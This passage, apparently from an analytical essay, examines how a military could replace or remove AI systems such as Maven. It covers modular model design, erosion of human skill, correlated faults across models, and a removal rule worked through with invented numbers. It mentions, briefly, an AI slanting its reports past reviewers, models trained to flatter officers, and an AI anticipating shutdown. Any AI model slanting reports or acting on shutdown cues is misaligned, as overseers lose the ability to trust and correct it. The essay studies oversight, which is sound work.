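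The parts inside the platform are much easier to change. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, an American rapid-response force, developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 software and AI companies took part. A contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped companies, while developers and soldiers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and revising. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse after the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it.

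Maven itself stayed in place through all of this. It connects satellites and other sensors to the people who choose targets, and those people to the units that fire. It also controls what each user may see, so allies can share the system without reading everything. A rival would have to rebuild these connections and permissions, and thousands of users would have to learn its product.

This stability is an advantage when the fault is in a model, because staff can keep their familiar tools while someone replaces it. It becomes a problem when the fault is in the platform, for example in how it ranks targets or which intelligence it leaves out. The government could have four approved language models and still have no substitute for the software that connects them.

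### A design for replaceable models

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design that would let a state change models without losing control of anything else. They wrote the paper in response to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They worry that a supplier can influence military decisions without any formal authority, by changing its terms, updating the model or threatening to withdraw it.

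Suppose a drone photographs what might be a missile launcher. In Wei and Shu's design, the image would go through these steps:

1. Software labels the image with its source and records how reliable that source is.
2. One or more commercial models analyse the image and return a report in a common format. They can't issue commands.
3. A layer of software that the state controls decides what to do with the report. It can accept it, send the image to another model, or refer the case to someone more senior.
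4. The state's own rules determine whether the report is admissible and which people must review it.
5. An authorised person approves or rejects any action.
6. A log records the model, its version, the instructions it received and what people did with its output.

The common format makes the models replaceable. If every model has to fill in the same report, the software that uses those reports never comes to depend on one vendor's way of writing. The state can also keep an approved version in use until it has tested the next one, and go back to the old one if the new one does badly.

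Wei and Shu also want every system to have a degraded mode, so that it can continue with less capability when a model is unavailable. They accept that stopping may be safer than carrying on without checks, but they consider a system brittle if nothing can take its place when it stops. They suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

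The design would limit what a misaligned model could do, since anything it wrote would have to pass through software and people outside its control before it could lead to a strike. The log would also help investigators who suspected the model. But the model could still slant its reports, and a reviewer who saw only the finished report might not notice.

Wei and Shu present a conceptual argument and have not built or tested the system. The state-controlled layer would need engineers that many governments don't have. In the American case, Palantir's platform already does much of that layer's work, so a ministry that hired a company to run the layer might just replace its dependence on a model vendor with dependence on a platform vendor. A common format could also discard whatever a new model does better than the old one. Somebody also has to work in the degraded mode, and Wei and Shu leave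 training and staffing as open problems, which may be the hardest.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The most quoted figure about Maven concerns staffing. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cell that handled urgent targets had more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance with Maven and about 20 people.

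That is a comparison between a war and an exercise. The 20 people did not face an enemy trying to deceive them or cut their communications, and some of the 2,000 may have done jobs that an exercise doesn't require. Probasco's team based its research on interviews in 2023 and 2024, many with people who had helped develop the system and had reason to be proud of it. But even if the true ratio is a tenth of the reported one, a headquarters that went back to the old methods would need ten times as many people as it has.

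Those people can disappear without anyone dismissing them. An army that can do the job with 20 people will stop training the others and give their posts to something else.

*Beyond Targeting*, a 2026 report from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that also published Probasco's work, argues that similar software could also reduce the staff needed to resupply artillery with ammunition and to plan daily air missions, which now follow a decades-old 72-hour timetable. According to CSET, the main obstacle is that much of the data exists only in individual units' slides and home-made spreadsheets. Staff would also need those slides and spreadsheets to do the work by hand, so a unit that replaces them with a shared database that only the AI can read quickly may lose its manual method as well as its clerks.

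The loss of capability may still be smaller than one would expect from the staff numbers. In early tests, human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Models have improved a great deal since then, but judging by these tests, a military that went back to human analysts might mostly lose speed.

Speed is also easy to overvalue. If American forces had struck 100 targets on the first day in Iran instead of 1,000, they could have lost well under 90 percent of the military result, because commanders would have chosen the most important targets first. T should measure lost results rather than lost strikes, and the war gave reasons to doubt that the two were closely related.

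### What happens to people's skills

A fallback also needs people who are still good at the work. The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from medicine. Researchers in Poland compared how well doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, before and after four medical centres began using AI to help, counting only examinations done without it.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a severe one. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

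The researchers had not expected such a large decline, partly because each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that he suspected the doctors had relied too much on the AI.

The result calls for caution because the study covered only 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors with a single AI system, and it was observational, as The Decoder notes. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the centres were doing far more colonoscopies after they introduced the AI, and tired doctors may miss more. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention because they were used to a machine highlighting what mattered, a habit that a few weeks of practice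 might correct.

In other ways the result could understate the danger for an army. The Polish doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies, whereas an analyst whose work passes to an AI may stop doing it altogether. American officers also change posts every two or three years, so five years after a war, most of the people in a targeting cell would have learned the job with the AI already there and would never have had the skill to do it without the AI.

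Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still fly the plane by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. A staff officer's work is also mostly mental.

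The US Navy provides a military example, though it involves GPS and not AI. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars because GPS seemed to have made the skill obsolete. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack GPS. Merchant officers still had to learn the method for ocean work, so there were people left to teach it. But few civilians practise military targeting, so an army that let that skill lapse might have nobody to teach it.

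Some Pentagon staff went back to Excel in March 2026 when they lost Claude. They had been using AI for a couple of years at most and still remembered the old way. Managers are now pushing their staff to use AI more. One official told Vincent that he refuses to see any work that his team hasn't run through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn to use it. He could just as easily require them to do some work without AI, which is what experts recommended for doctors after the Polish results. In 2013, American aviation regulators similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

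### A replacement with the same fault

A government that replaces an AI it distrusts may find that the new one has the same fault. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated. They make the point in general terms, without measurements.

In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. A wrong answer on a test differs from a wrong aim, so this doesn't establish that rival models would be misaligned in the same way. But the likely causes overlap. AI companies train on much of the same text and reward their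 models in similar ways, often for answers that people like. If that training teaches one model to tell officers what they want to hear, it could teach its replacement to do the same.

If the overseers know what the fault is, they can test for it before switching models. They could give both models the old cases that the current one got wrong and see whether the replacement does better. If they only suspect that something is wrong, a good result is much weaker evidence that the replacement is better, because they may have tested for the wrong thing.

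Shared faults also weaken the policy of using several models. When two models disagree, an officer knows that at least one is wrong, but their agreement is reassuring only if they tend to fail in different ways. An officer who sees three models with the same faults approve a target may feel much safer than he should.

Human analysts who replace an AI could repeat its mistakes if they learned what a target looks like from its lists. Wei and Shu describe how people can gradually adapt their expectations to a dominant model, until the institution's practice resembles the vendor's. People who learned the job before the AI arrived are therefore especially valuable, but they are also the first to retire.

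### The removal rule with invented numbers

The removal rule, which favours removal when H is greater than T + P + R, shows how these points interact over time. The numbers below are invented. H is 10 throughout, and each cell adds T, P and R in that order.

| | During the war | Just after the war | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the general | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 | 1 + 8 + 3 = 12 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
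| Taking back the AI's role | 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 | 9 + 6 + 2 = 17 |
| Replacing the AI with another | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 |

Dismissing the general would do the government too much harm during the war and just after it. Peace lowers T because nobody needs him to win the next battle, but his fame is then at its height, and P rises to 8. Five years later most people have stopped thinking about him, and the government can dismiss him with little trouble.

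The government can take back the AI's role only in the period just after the war. During the fighting, it can't assemble enough trained people to do the work. Once the fighting stops, there is less work to do, and the government still employs people who remember how to do it. Five years later those people have left, and P has doubled because the vendor has more contracts and more politicians have committed themselves to the system. The government would therefore miss its chance if it waited for the public to lose interest, as it sensibly could with a general.

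Replacing the AI with another AI passes at every date. P is slightly higher than for returning the role to people during the war. This assumes that a wartime return could be seen as temporary, whereas a new contract gives the losing vendor a reason to sue.

But a swap removes the harm only if the new model lacks the fault. If f is the probability that the new model has it too, the expected benefit is not 10 but

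10 × (1 − f).

During the war, when swapping costs 9, it is worthwhile only if f, the chance of a shared fault, is below 10 percent. The limit rises to 50 percent just after the war and falls to 20 percent five years later. If f is 30 percent, the benefit is 7, and swapping is worthwhile only in the period just after the war.

The most important assumption is that H stays at 10. If peace made the general more dangerous and his H rose above 12, the government should dismiss him at the height of his fame. An AI's H would probably grow as it gained permissions, and if it reached 18, taking back the role would be worthwhile at all three dates. The timing therefore matters most for an AI that is worrying but not obviously catastrophic, and overseers impressed by a victory may well mistake a catastrophic AI for one of these.

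The chance to take back the role is also narrow. The total is 9, and one more point of T, P or R would bring it to 10 and remove that chance. No single change would preserve it for five years either. If the experienced staff stayed and T remained at 5, the total would still be 5 + 6 + 2 = 13. If the politics stayed the same and P remained at 3, it would be 9 + 3 + 2 = 14.

Retained staff and rehearsals can make a difference if they are good enough. Suppose the ministry keeps analysts who do some of the work by hand all year, and twice a year it switches the AI off for a week. Five years after the war, that might reduce T from 9 to 3, for a total of 11, which still isn't enough. But rehearsals should also lower P, because the government could point to weeks in which its forces managed without the AI, and units that had coped would complain less. If P fell from 6 to 4, the total would be 9.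 During a war, the same preparations might reduce T from 12 to 5, which would also give a total of 9.

The ministry has to pay for these preparations every year, whether or not it ever removes the AI, and they are worth buying mainly as insurance against the worst cases. If H is 10, the ministry's best choice five years on without the preparations is to keep the AI and accept an expected harm of 10. With them, it can remove the AI at a cost of 9, which saves only 1. If H is 30, removal is worthwhile either way, but the preparations reduce its cost from 17 to 9, which saves 8.

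The analysts would be useful for other reasons too. They could keep the work going if an enemy jammed the network or a vendor withdrew its model. They could read some of the raw intelligence and compare it with the AI's summaries, which would give the overseers better evidence about whether the AI is misaligned. And if the ministry switched the AI off regularly, an AI that noticed preparations for a shutdown would have less reason to conclude that the shutdown was permanent.
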